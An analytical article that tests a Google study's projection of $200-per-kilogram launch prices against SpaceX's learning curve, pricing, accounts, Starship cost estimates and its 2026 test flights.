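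Jones and colleagues find the same "circular dependency" in almost every proposed market for very large rockets, from space tourism to solar power stations. The exception is large satellite constellations, which already exist. The researchers expect broadband satellites to provide most of the early business, with larger projects following if prices fall. Not all of that business would go to SpaceX, though. Amazon's broadband constellation has contracted for as many as 27 launches on New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, and those would add nothing to the cumulative mass on which SpaceX's learning curve depends.

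*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses a figure from Musk of 10,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt. At that ratio, 370,000 tonnes of satellites would provide 37 gigawatts of orbital computing. At the Starlink v2 mini's mass-to-power ratio, the same mass would provide about 18 gigawatts of solar power. Some of the mass would replace satellites that had reached the end of their five-year lives, so the capacity in orbit at any one time would be smaller. Broadband satellites and other cargo would make up some of the tonnage, so computing would need to supply less of it.

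The launch bill is a smaller obstacle, because large technology companies could afford it. If every kilogram sold at the price on the study's curve, customers would pay about $108 billion for all 370,000 tonnes, or some $11 billion a year, not counting the satellites. Starlink alone brought in about $11.8 billion in 2025, according to Jones and colleagues.

Timing is a harder problem because every customer pays more than $200 until the price falls to that level. Half of the mass is launched during the last doubling, as the price falls from $250 to $200, and three-quarters is launched after the price drops below about $313. If orbital computing were viable only at $200 or less, it could not supply any of the demand needed to reach that price unless its owners were willing to lose money for years.

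In practice the threshold is not strict. A company that faces expensive electricity on the ground, or cannot get a grid connection, might start at $300 or $400. SpaceX, which launches its own satellites at cost, can also be its own first customer. It has proposed a constellation of up to one million data center satellites, and Musk has acknowledged that building on that scale would be a "forcing function" for Starship. SpaceX's own demand is the most plausible source of the launches needed to lower the price, but relying on it would be awkward for Google, because a competitor would gain the flight experience and decide how much of the savings to pass on.

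### Is launch like solar power?

The researchers' main evidence that a 20% learning rate can last is that solar panels have kept to about that rate for more than 40 years. Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues (2023), in *The momentum of the solar energy transition*, say solar power's cost has fallen by almost three orders of magnitude. They attribute its high learning rate to panels being simple, modular and easy to reproduce on a huge scale.

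The history of solar cells also suggests that an industry can escape the circular dependency between price and demand if somebody is willing to pay more than the eventual price. Solar cells first sold to customers with few alternatives, such as satellite builders and users in remote places. Governments then paid for much larger volumes. Germany used feed-in tariffs, which guaranteed solar producers a favorable price for their electricity, and the resulting investment brought costs down far enough for ordinary markets. Launch has had some similar help. NASA supported the development of Falcon 9 through a program to encourage private cargo rockets, and Starlink has since become a large and steady customer for SpaceX.

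The projected pace of doublings is also in line with solar's history. Terzi and Nicoli (2026) report in *From Sputnik to Starship* that solar prices fell 99.8%, from $130 per watt in 1975 to $0.31 in 2023. If prices fell about 20% with each doubling, that decline implies roughly one doubling every two years. The Suncatcher projection needs just under ten doublings in the 17 years from 2018 to 2035, which is only slightly faster.

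Solar prices fell unevenly, however. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* finds a long-run learning rate of 20.1%, but with a plateau around 2008, when refined silicon was scarce. Manufacturers then expanded too far, and prices dropped below the curve. *Cost Dynamics of Clean Energy Technologies* finds that the 20% rate fits 1976 to 2008 well, but that prices fell substantially faster over the next decade. A learning rate can therefore hold over several decades even if the price at a given moment is well off the curve. A projection to the mid-2030s covers only about ten years, so the fall in price it predicts is more reliable than the date.

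The larger difficulty is that SpaceX's learning rate comes from a handful of prices for three very different rockets, whereas solar's comes from decades of prices for much the same product, made in enormous numbers. The study's plot of the lowest price achieved against cumulative mass launched looks more like a staircase than a curve, with major breaks, identified in the caption, at the introduction of Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy. A line drawn through the steps gives their average slope, but SpaceX got from one step to the next by designing a new rocket, not by launching the old one more often.

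Terzi and Nicoli's larger dataset, with more than 330 rocket configurations, supports the same conclusion. They find a decline of 21.2% per doubling across all rockets, but only about 6% to 8% within a single rocket family. Since 1995, the shift of cargo to cheaper rockets has reduced average costs more than learning within families has. They therefore distinguish a learning curve, which describes one product improving with practice, from an experience curve, which also includes new generations of technology. Over six decades and many designs, an experience curve can be fairly regular even though each new rocket changes costs abruptly. Three rockets from one company are too few to tell whether the next one will fit the pattern.

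The price fell about 17-fold in two steps from Falcon 1 to Falcon Heavy, or roughly fourfold per step. Another fourfold step would put Starship at about $440 per kilogram. To reach $200, SpaceX would then have to cut the price by more than half, either by improving Starship with practice or by replacing it. Two steps are too few to support a forecast, but if the pattern held, $200 would require either an unusually large step or a typical one followed by years of improvement.

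Reuse weakens the comparison with solar further. Solar manufacturers gain experience by making more panels, but SpaceX can put more mass in orbit by reflying rockets it has already built. If each Starship and each booster flew ten times, 1,800 launches would require about 180 of each, and at a hundred flights apiece they would require 18. SpaceX would get little practice at mass production, so most of the learning would have to come from flying, inspecting and repairing the same vehicles. It may well improve quickly at those tasks, but the history of solar panels provides no evidence of how quickly.

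The researchers write that they are assessing only "what the underlying economics could theoretically support", not trying to predict the actual future price of launch. They also list regulation, competition and unforeseen technical problems as sources of uncertainty. The 370,000 tonnes therefore indicates how large the launch business might have to become for $200 to be realistic, though SpaceX could launch that much and still charge more.

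## Have launch prices followed the projected curve?

Launch prices have not followed the projected curve so far. SpaceX has now launched more than 18 times as much cargo as it had when Falcon Heavy first flew in 2018, and a 20% learning rate would have brought its price down to about $700 per kilogram. Customers pay at least five times that for a Falcon 9. Starship could still lower prices enough to meet the projection, but since 2018 they have barely fallen with experience.

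### What the curve implies today

The best count of SpaceX's cargo comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed shortly before selling shares to the public in June 2026. By the end of March it had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit. That is 4.2 doublings of the 400 tonnes at the start of the curve, so the implied price is:

$1,800 × 0.8^4.2 ≈ $700 per kilogram

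Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found learning rates from 18% to 24%, which imply prices from about $780 down to $570. If SpaceX kept up its early-2026 pace, its total would pass 9,000 tonnes by the end of the year, and the price on the main curve would be about $660.

SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes in 2025, far less than the 3,900 tonnes implied by the University of Cambridge figures. The university's economists count the most each rocket could have carried, while SpaceX counts the cargo on board, and Falcon 9 has averaged only about 13 tonnes per flight since 2023. Starting from the lower figure, SpaceX would have to increase its yearly tonnage by about 50% a year, not 39%, to launch the 370,000 tonnes that the projection requires by the end of 2035. Its tonnage grew by 40% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and was 24% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

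### What customers pay

The list prices in the table come from New Space Economy, a trade website. The last column divides them by 17.5 tonnes, the most Falcon 9 can carry when SpaceX recovers the booster. Unlike the curve, the list prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | SpaceX's cumulative mass (t) | Price per kg on the curve | Falcon 9 list price | Falcon 9 price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
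| 2018 | 400 | $1,800 | $62 million | $3,540 |
| 2022 | 1,700 | $1,130 | $67 million | $3,830 |
| Early 2026 | 7,400 | $700 | $74 million | $4,230 |

After inflation, the price of a Falcon 9 launch has fallen about 6% since 2018, from about $79 million in 2025 dollars to the current $74 million. Over 4.2 doublings, that is a learning rate of about 1.5%. If the price had fallen 20% with each doubling, a launch would now cost about $31 million.

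The Suncatcher researchers' figure for Falcon 9, $3,600 per kilogram, is close to the 2018 list price and a little low for 2026. But their curve starts from Falcon Heavy and tracks the lowest price SpaceX has achieved with each class of rocket. SpaceX has introduced no cheaper rocket since Falcon Heavy, so by this measure the price has stayed at $1,800 per kilogram through more than four doublings.

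SpaceX's prices have always fallen in steps, so a flat stretch between one rocket and the next is normal and doesn't rule out the projection. But the longer prices stay flat, the further they have to fall with the next rocket to return to the projected curve. Starship would now have to enter service at less than $700 per kilogram.

Small satellites cost much more per kilogram to launch. In 2026 SpaceX charges $350,000 to launch up to 50 kg to sun-synchronous orbit on a rideshare mission, and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. The per-kilogram rate is ten times the price on the curve. A full Suncatcher constellation would fill whole rockets, so it would avoid the rideshare rate.

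SpaceX's revenue gives another measure of what customers pay. In 2025 the company earned about $2.6 billion from Launch Services, its fixed-price business of putting customers' payloads into orbit, and launched 312 tonnes for customers, which works out to more than $8,000 per kilogram. The true average is probably higher, because some of the 312 tonnes may have flown under separate government contracts.

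This average is far above the list price per kilogram mainly because customers rarely fill the rocket. The 43 customer launches in 2025 carried about 7 tonnes each, while SpaceX's launches for itself carried about 16. Many customers also need higher orbits or extra services. Google could pay less per kilogram than these customers by filling a rocket with identical satellites, as SpaceX does with Starlink, so the list price per kilogram is a better guide to what Google would pay.

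### What launches cost SpaceX

Prices alone can't show whether SpaceX's own costs have followed the curve, but its accounts provide limited evidence. In 2025 its Space segment, which covers rockets and spacecraft but not Starlink, had revenue of $4,086 million and an operating loss of $657 million after spending $3,004 million on research and development, mostly on Starship. Without that spending, the segment would have had an operating profit of about $2,350 million, or 57% of revenue.

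Starlink launches don't distort the 57% figure much, because SpaceX records no revenue for them and counts their cost as part of the satellites. But the segment also includes flying astronauts and cargo for NASA and developing spacecraft for the government, so 57% is not the margin on an ordinary Falcon 9 launch.

The accounts allow a rough upper limit on the cost of a launch. Apart from research and development, the segment's expenses came to about $1,740 million. If all of that had gone on the 43 customer launches, each would have cost $40 million, or $2,300 per kilogram with a full load. The real figure must be lower, since the total includes spacecraft and government development work.

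Applying the 57% margin to the study's $3,600 price gives a cost of about $1,550 per kilogram. At 75%, the highest margin the researchers cite, the cost would be $900. An estimate of about $1,000 from ARK Invest, an investment firm, falls within that range, though it isn't based on SpaceX's books. All of these figures are above $700, and a curve for cost would now be even lower than that, because it would have started below Falcon Heavy's price. SpaceX's costs are therefore probably above the curve too, though by less than its prices. One reason is that SpaceX still builds a new upper stage for every Falcon 9 flight.

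Reuse lowered SpaceX's costs again in 2025, but the list price of a Falcon 9 did not fall with them. SpaceX reports that its Space segment's cost of revenue, mainly the cost of serving customers, fell by $189 million that year because each booster flew more often. Customer launches fell only from 45 to 43.

SpaceX does not disclose what a single launch costs, what each customer pays, or what it would charge Starlink if Starlink were a separate company. The missing Starlink price matters most for the learning curve because SpaceX's own payloads made up 86% of the mass it launched in 2025. Most of the experience that is supposed to lower the price therefore came from launching payloads that had no price.

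SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. That is close to the $200 in Google's analysis, but it excludes SpaceX's profit. If SpaceX kept a 57% margin, a customer would pay about $430 per kilogram.

### Why SpaceX can keep the savings

How far a company can raise its prices above its costs depends on what else its customers could buy. SpaceX says it has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, so many customers have no good alternative. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) points out that even Starlink's main competitors, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, use SpaceX rockets, and warns that technology companies could come to depend on SpaceX for power in orbit as well.

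A monopolist usually passes on part of a cost saving, because a lower price attracts more buyers. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it passes on half, so if SpaceX's cost fell by $800 per kilogram, its price would fall by $400. SpaceX would have reason to pass on more if a lower price opened up a large new market. Orbital data centers might be one, since their owners would launch very little at $3,600 per kilogram and perhaps thousands of tonnes at $200.

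But SpaceX also launches rockets for its own use, and those launches rose from 89 in 2024 to 122 in 2025, while customer launches fell slightly. The business that includes Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. When SpaceX is short of rockets, selling a launch to someone else means putting up fewer satellites of its own, so it has little reason to sell launches cheaply. The company expects its own businesses to take most of the growth in its launch capacity, and it plans to give a significant share to AI. Google would be competing with SpaceX's own AI satellites for room on the same rockets.

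Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recognize that SpaceX's margins are high, but argue that they depend on a near-monopoly and will shrink as competitors such as Blue Origin and Rocket Lab enter the market. There is a precedent for competition weakening a dominant launch company. United Launch Alliance (ULA) dominated American launch by the mid-2000s, according to *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2025). SpaceX then took over much of the market with Falcon 9.

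Competition has a drawback, though, if launch companies learn by flying. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026), in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, model the American market on the assumption that past launches make a rocket cheaper and more reliable. They use the model to study the 2006 merger that created ULA, which removed a competitor but could have allowed the merged company to learn faster. The same tradeoff affects Google's projection, because Blue Origin's launches put pressure on SpaceX's margin without adding to SpaceX's experience.

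The competitor's costs also limit how far competition can push the price down. Terzi and Nicoli cite estimates of about $1,000 per kilogram for Starship when it enters service and $1,500 for Blue Origin's New Glenn. At those costs, SpaceX could charge $1,400 and still undercut New Glenn. For competition to force the price down to $200, a second company would need costs close to $200, but New Glenn discards its upper stage on every flight. Blue Origin could sell launches at a loss for a while, since its founder, Jeff Bezos, provides most of its funding. That might help an early customer, but Google couldn't count on it through the 2030s.

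### What other forecasters expect

Terzi and Nicoli base their forecast on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. Over that period, the average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell from about $87,000 to $3,868, in 2024 dollars. Their central forecast is $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040. If the cost fell at a steady rate between those dates, it would be about $700 in 2035, around the time Google's researchers project $200.

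Part of the gap comes from what each team measures. Terzi and Nicoli average all the world's rockets, including expensive ones that governments keep to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The Suncatcher curve follows the cheapest rocket from a single company, so it starts from $1,800 instead of $3,868. A worldwide average of $300 in 2040 could therefore include some launches at $200 or less.

Terzi and Nicoli also set out to measure cost, not price. Their figures cover manufacturing and overhead but exclude rocket development. For recent years, however, the figures may partly reflect prices. SpaceX accounts for about three-quarters of the payload, so an average of $3,868 suggests that their figure for Falcon 9 is closer to its list price than to the lower estimates of what SpaceX spends.

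Terzi and Nicoli's long-run learning rate of 21.2% is close to Google's. They find a much faster decline since the Cold War, about 44% per doubling, and a statistical test shows a further break in 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew. Their forecast uses the faster rate since 2010 instead of the long-run rate and assumes that yearly payload grows by 13%.

That choice makes a very large difference. If the cost falls 21.2% with each doubling of the total payload ever launched, going from $3,868 to $300 would take almost 11 doublings, or a more than 1,600-fold increase. With 13% annual growth, the total would increase less than 50-fold by 2040, even if nothing had flown before 2025, and the average cost would still be above $1,000.

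The $300 forecast therefore depends on prices falling as fast as they have since 2010, a period in which much of the world's cargo moved to Falcon 9. Falcon 9 now carries most of that cargo, so the same shift cannot happen again without another, much cheaper rocket. Terzi and Nicoli acknowledge this and say future price reductions will rely very heavily on SpaceX's ability to expand its use of Starship.

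They also test slower growth. An automatic extrapolation of past payload, which assumes no new boom, still gives a fall of 45% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, to roughly $2,100 and $970. When they fitted their model to data up to 2015 and used it to predict the next ten years, costs fell faster than predicted, so their method may be too cautious. Terzi says in Choi's *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* that the industry seems to be at a structural break, when forecasting is especially hard.

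None of this forecasts what customers will pay. Terzi and Nicoli warn that a near-monopoly has a strong incentive to charge more than a competitive market would allow. High prices would also reduce the amount of cargo launched and so slow the fall in costs.

Jones and colleagues instead estimate what a Starship flight might cost, assuming a full load of 150 tonnes. In their first scenario, the rocket costs $100 million to build and each flight costs $35 million for propellant, maintenance and ground work. They add the rocket's remaining book value to the cost of each flight, so the cost per kilogram starts at $900 and falls to $233 after ten uses, when the book value reaches zero. The final figure is $133 in the second scenario, which assumes cheaper operations, and $67 in the third, which also assumes that the rocket costs only $50 million to build.

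These final figures leave out the cost of building the rocket. Spreading that cost evenly over ten flights gives averages of about $300, $200 and $100 per kilogram. These are hypothetical costs for a rocket that SpaceX has not yet fully reused, and they include no profit. With a 57% margin, prices would be about $700, $465 and $230 per kilogram, so Google would pay slightly more than $200 even in the most optimistic scenario.

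## What does the study estimate a Starship launch would cost?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram or less if every part of the rocket flew ten times, and $15 or less if every part flew a hundred times. For the ten-flight case, they estimate that the price would be below $250 per kilogram even with a generous profit for SpaceX. This is their second argument that $200 is plausible by the mid-2030s. It relies on what the rocket might cost to build and run, not on a learning rate, so it doesn't give a date. In principle, SpaceX could average ten flights per rocket well before it made the 1,800 launches that the learning curve requires.

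### Adding up a flight

The estimate is for Starship 4, which SpaceX was still only planning in May 2026, according to New Space Economy (2026). It would have a longer upper stage than the current version and 42 engines in total. The researchers took its dimensions, payload and engine count from a summary Musk posted on X in 2025. They used Falcon 9 data to estimate how often launches fail and how much SpaceX would spend on refurbishment between flights, which they put at about 1% of the vehicle's cost.

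They don't publish a formula or a build cost. A natural way to combine the costs they name is:

launch cost per kilogram = (*B* / *n* + *f* × *B* + *P*) / *m*

As before, *B* is the build cost, *n* the reuse count and *m* the payload. For each flight, refurbishment costs a fraction *f* of *B*, and propellant costs *P*. Failures shorten the average rocket's life, so they reduce *n*.

With no reuse, the researchers estimate a launch cost of about $460 per kilogram, or $92 million for a flight carrying 200 tonnes. They estimate propellant at $8 per kilogram of payload, or $1.6 million per flight, which leaves about $90 million for the rocket itself. The last two columns of the table use that $90 million to reconstruct the other results. This reconstruction is not the researchers' own working, and it ignores failures.

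| Case | Published cost per kg | Rebuilt, refurbishment as a share of the whole rocket | Rebuilt, refurbishment as a share of $34 million of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | about $460 | $460 | $460 |
| 10 flights, 1% refurbishment | $60 or less | $58 | $55 |
| 100 flights, 1% refurbishment | $15 or less | $17 | $14 |
| 100 flights, 15% refurbishment | $38 | $80 | $38 |

If refurbishment is a percentage of the whole rocket's cost, the ten-flight result fits the published figure, but the hundred-flight result is slightly too high and the 15% result is more than double the published one. All the results fit if the percentage applies to about $34 million of hardware. That hardware might be one of the rocket's two stages or the parts that need regular work, but the researchers don't specify.

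The study includes the 15% case to test what happens if Starship is harder to refurbish than Falcon 9, but it reports the result only for a rocket that flies 100 times. For ten flights, the reconstruction gives $79 per kilogram if the 15% applies to $34 million of hardware and $121 per kilogram if it applies to the whole rocket.

Reuse can't reduce the cost of propellant, so that cost is the minimum for a launch. The researchers assume $200 a tonne for liquid oxygen and at most $700 a tonne for liquid methane. Starship's engines burn about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen with each tonne of methane, so a tonne of propellant costs about $310. At that price, $1.6 million buys roughly 5,200 tonnes. The current upper stage holds 1,600 tonnes, according to SpaceX, and the remaining 3,600 tonnes is a plausible load for the much larger booster. A longer Starship 4 would probably need somewhat more propellant.

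The researchers use the price of kerosene, another rocket fuel, as their methane price. They reason that methane costs less than kerosene for the same amount of energy, so $700 per tonne should be a safe upper limit. Methane could still cost a little more per tonne, because a tonne of it holds more energy. But even if oxygen and methane both cost twice as much as assumed, the launch cost would rise by only $8 per kilogram.

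### From cost to price

To get from SpaceX's cost to a customer's price, the researchers add a profit margin:

launch price = launch cost / (1 − margin)

At a 75% margin, three-quarters of the price is profit, so the price is four times the cost. A cost of $60 per kilogram becomes a price of $240, which is why the researchers put the price at under $250. The 75% figure is the highest estimate of SpaceX's current margin that they cite, and it comes from a 2024 article on the website of WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster, not from SpaceX's accounts.

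So ten flights per rocket would not be quite enough for a $200 price if SpaceX kept a margin that high. Its cost would have to fall to $50, which takes about 12 flights per rocket in the reconstruction. A 70% margin would turn a $60 cost into a $200 price. The same cost would give a price of about $140 at a 57% margin, which is what SpaceX's Space segment had in 2025 before research and development.

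The researchers expect competition to reduce SpaceX's margin, and on their cost figures a small reduction would bring the price down to $200 per kilogram. But if SpaceX used each Starship only once, it could not charge $200 even with no profit. A 75% margin would then put the price at about $1,840 per kilogram, roughly the figure the researchers use for Falcon Heavy.

### Half the payload

The 200-tonne payload is planned for a future version of Starship. SpaceX currently advertises "100+" tonnes. The Space Review reported in May 2026 that V3, the version SpaceX intends to put into service, would carry up to 100 tonnes. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) also used 100 tonnes in its cost estimates for power stations in orbit.

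Halving the payload doubles the cost per kilogram if the rocket still costs the same to build and fly. The published $60 per kilogram becomes $120, the $15 becomes $30, and the minimum set by propellant rises to $16. The table shows the effect at different reuse counts, using the version of the reconstruction that fits all the published results.

| Flights per rocket | Cost per kg, 200 t payload | Price per kg at a 75% margin | Cost per kg, 100 t payload | Price per kg at a 75% margin |
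|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $460 | $1,840 | $920 | $3,680 |
| 5 | $100 | $400 | $200 | $800 |
| 10 | $55 | $220 | $110 | $440 |
| 20 | $32 | $130 | $65 | $260 |
| 100 | $14 | $57 | $28 | $114 |

If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, SpaceX would need to fly each rocket about 30 times to charge $200 per kilogram at a 75% margin. At a 57% margin, it would need about 14 flights per rocket, compared with six if each carried 200 tonnes. The 100-tonne figures slightly overstate the number of flights the current Starship would need, because it is smaller than Starship 4 and should cost a little less to build and fuel.

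The no-reuse case is too pessimistic about payload, because a rocket that doesn't have to land can use all its propellant for the climb and leave out its landing equipment. *Tracking Starship's Progress with Additional Flights on the Horizon*, an early 2024 analysis by Kuhr and Islam for the trade publication Payload, reports that SpaceX expected a future version of Starship to carry about 200 tonnes if it recovered both stages and 400 if it recovered neither. At 400 tonnes, a $92 million flight would cost $230 per kilogram. But SpaceX would have to build a new rocket, with dozens of engines, for every launch.

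### What Falcon 9 can and can't show

Outside estimates for Falcon 9 support the 1% refurbishment figure. Refurbishing a booster costs roughly $250,000 per flight, according to the financial newsletter longyield. A new booster costs about $30 million, according to an analysis by the aerospace researcher Brian Basson, as described on the trade site SmallSat News (donmcgee, 2026). Refurbishment therefore costs about 0.8% as much as a new booster.

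That figure covers only the booster, because Falcon 9's upper stage is not reused. Starship's upper stage is harder to recover than a booster. It enters the atmosphere at more than 7 km per second, while a Falcon 9 booster separates at roughly 2, so each kilogram has to shed more than ten times as much energy. The closest precedent for reusing such a stage is the Space Shuttle's orbiter, and the shuttle remained far more expensive per kilogram than Falcon 9. Starship's designers have tried to avoid the shuttle's problems, but Falcon 9 data can't be used to tell whether they have succeeded. The researchers acknowledge the pitfalls of projecting from Falcon 9 and describe their result as indicative.

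Refurbishment is also a small part of the cost of a Falcon 9 flight. The same newsletter estimates the cost of one more flight with a well-used booster at just under $28 million, more than a hundred times the cost of refurbishing the booster. Much of the difference is the cost of the new upper stage, which a fully reusable Starship would avoid. But SpaceX would still have to pay launch crews, maintain its pads and prepare each customer's cargo.

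The researchers' listed costs exclude this work, which could easily cost more than propellant. With a 200-tonne payload, every extra $2 million per flight adds $10 per kilogram. The fixed cost per kilogram also depends on how often the rocket flies. If Starship's launch sites and staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), they would add $28 per kilogram at 180 flights a year and $200 at 25.

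#### Reuse counts and failures

Ten flights would be few for a Falcon 9 booster. SpaceX spreads a booster's cost over 25 flights in its accounts, and its most-used boosters have flown at least 35 times. If both Starship stages averaged 25 flights, the reconstruction gives $28 per kilogram at 200 tonnes. A hundred flights would be far more than any Falcon 9 booster has made, and no Starship upper stage has yet shown that it can be reused even as often as those boosters.

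The two stages may also last for different numbers of flights. Suppose the upper stage accounts for $40 million of the $90 million build cost. Discarding it on every flight would cost $200 per kilogram with a 200-tonne payload, however often the booster flew. The payload would be larger, though, because the upper stage would not have to land, and Jones and colleagues list 250 tonnes for a Starship that returns only its booster. With that payload and ten flights per booster, the total would be about $190 per kilogram before any profit. A price of $200 per kilogram with a normal margin therefore depends on recovering the upper stage.

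Failures limit the benefit of a long-lasting design. If each flight has a probability *p* of destroying the rocket, a rocket built for *n* flights makes on average:

average flights = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p*

If one flight in a hundred ends in the loss of the rocket, a rocket built for a hundred flights averages 63. If one in ten does, it averages only ten flights, which raises SpaceX's cost to the ten-flight estimate. A rocket built for ten flights falls short by much less, averaging 9.6 flights at the lower loss rate and 6.5 at the higher one. The $15 estimate therefore requires Starship to be extremely reliable as well as durable, while the $60 estimate could hold despite an occasional loss.

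#### Development costs

The estimate covers building and flying the rocket, but the researchers list no allowance for designing it. SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). That comes to about $40 per kilogram, or two-thirds of the ten-flight cost, if spread over the 370,000 tonnes in the learning-curve projection. It comes to about $144 per kilogram if spread over the 104,000 tonnes that would bring the price to $300 per kilogram.

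SpaceX has already spent that money, so it doesn't affect the cost of the next flight and doesn't have to determine the price. But investors will want it back, which gives SpaceX a reason to keep its margin high for as long as it can.

### How other estimates compare

Other estimates of the build cost are close to the $90 million implied by the study. Kuhr and Islam expected that SpaceX could build a complete Starship for less than $100 million within a couple of years, once development was over. They calculated a cost of about $500 per kilogram without reuse. They also estimated that each engine cost about $1 million, so the 42 engines of Starship 4 would account for nearly half of the $90 million.

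The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* also gives a build cost of about $90 million and describes SpaceX's target as $10 to $100 per kilogram, assuming each vehicle flies a hundred times. The lower end of that range is hard to reconcile with the study's figures. Spreading $90 million over a hundred flights of 200 tonnes each gives $4.50 per kilogram, and propellant brings the total to $12.50 before any refurbishment. To reach $10, SpaceX would need a cheaper rocket, a larger payload or several hundred flights per vehicle.

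Estimates of the cost of each flight differ much more. Jones and colleagues' scenarios put it at 20% to 35% of the cost of a new rocket. For a $90 million rocket, that is $18 million to $32 million a flight, or $90 to $158 per kilogram at 200 tonnes. Adding the cost of the rocket, spread over a hundred flights, brings the total to about $95 to $162 per kilogram, at least six times the study's $15. These percentages are assumptions too, but they include the ground work missing from the study's list. If they are about right, even a Starship that flies a hundred times would cost too much for SpaceX to charge $200 per kilogram and keep a 57% margin.

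The target SpaceX gave investors, $185 per kilogram or less, is also less ambitious than the study's estimate. It is three times the ten-flight figure, and in the reconstruction a 200-tonne Starship would reach it by its third flight. Either SpaceX was being cautious with investors or it expects costs that the study leaves out.

The financial analyst Tim Farrar expects much higher costs for the next few years. He wrote in May 2026 that a launch might cost as much as $100 million, or $1,000 per kilogram, while SpaceX still has to build a new upper stage for each flight, according to *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026). This is more than Kuhr and Islam expected an entire new Starship to cost, so Farrar probably either expects a more expensive rocket or includes a share of SpaceX's overheads. Google's researchers are instead estimating what a launch could cost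 once reuse is routine.

Customers may not benefit much at first even if launch costs fall quickly. Kasaboski (2026) predicts in *SpaceX's Starship*, a report for the consultancy Analysys Mason, that Starship will increase launch rates and lower prices by less than the satellite industry expects.

One reported price for a Starship launch is consistent with that view. Voyager plans to launch its Starlab space station on a single Starship for $90 million, according to Live in the Future. That is about what the study implies SpaceX would spend to build the rocket. If the rocket flew ten times at the study's estimated cost of $12 million a flight, SpaceX would keep 87% of the price. Google could expect a discount, because a space station is an unusual cargo and Google would be buying many launches. But to pay $200 per kilogram, it would have to get a full Starship launch for $40 million if the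 rocket carried 200 tonnes of cargo, or $20 million if it carried 100 tonnes.

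## How close is Starship to the performance the study assumes?

Starship made rapid progress in 2026 but is still far from the rocket that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume. It has carried at most about 52 tonnes of satellites into orbit on one flight, compared with 200 tonnes in the study. SpaceX has caught boosters and an upper stage, but never both on the same flight, and it has not reflown an upper stage. It had launched Starship four times in 2026 by 7 December, while the learning-curve projection needs an average of 180 flights a year.

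### Four flights in 2026

All four flights used version 3 (V3), which has more powerful engines than earlier Starships. Its booster, Super Heavy, has 33 of them, and its upper stage, Ship, has six.

| Flight | Launch date | Path | Starlink V3 satellites | Booster | Upper stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 May | Suborbital | 0 | Engine failures, not recovered | Not recovered |
| 13 | 24 July | Suborbital | 20 | Hard splashdown | Recovered from the sea |
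| 14 | 28 September | Orbital | 26 | No recovery planned | No recovery planned |
| 15 | 13 November | Orbital | 26 | Catch called off, booster lost | Caught by the launch tower |

On Flight 12, one booster engine shut down early during the climb and others failed to run properly on the way back, according to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026). Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* reports that SpaceX could not fly again until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, closed its investigation. SpaceX then aborted its first attempt at Flight 13 just after ignition and launched eight days later.

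Flight 13 carried 20 of SpaceX's new Starlink V3 internet satellites, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*. The flight was deliberately suborbital, so the satellites could not stay in space. The booster came down on target but hit the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). The upper stage survived its splashdown. Dinner (2026), in *The 1st SpaceX Starship to survive a launch to space*, reports that it arrived back at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in South Texas, in October and that engineers there planned to study it.

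Starship first reached orbit on Flight 14 and released 26 satellites there. SpaceX had deliberately kept the 13 earlier flights below orbital speed, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship* (2026).

On Flight 15, SpaceX hoped to catch both stages with the mechanical arms on its launch tower. According to Wall's *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (2026), the booster diverted to the Gulf after a low-fuel alarm. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that it exploded. The upper stage reached an orbit about 275 km high and released another 26 satellites. It returned on 14 November, about 22.5 hours after liftoff, and the tower caught it. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) confirms that this was the first catch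 of an upper stage.

Flight 16 had not taken place by 7 December. According to *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026), SpaceX had fired all six upper-stage engines on the ground and was aiming to launch on 16 December at the earliest.

### A quarter of the payload

Jones and colleagues say a Starlink V3 satellite weighs up to 2,000 kg, so a batch of 26 weighs at most 52 tonnes, about a quarter of the payload in Google's study. The two orbital flights together delivered no more than 104 tonnes, roughly what eight average Falcon 9 launches carry. If every Starship carried 52 tonnes, SpaceX would need about 7,100 flights to launch the study's 370,000 tonnes, or about 710 a year for a decade.

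These were test flights, though, and SpaceX chose to fly them partly empty. It has said that later missions could carry up to 60 of the same satellites. Sixty would weigh 120 tonnes at 2,000 kg each, or 100 tonnes at about 1,670 kg each, which fits the "100+" tonnes SpaceX advertises. Flight 16 is due to carry 26 again, according to *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026), so it will not test a heavier load.

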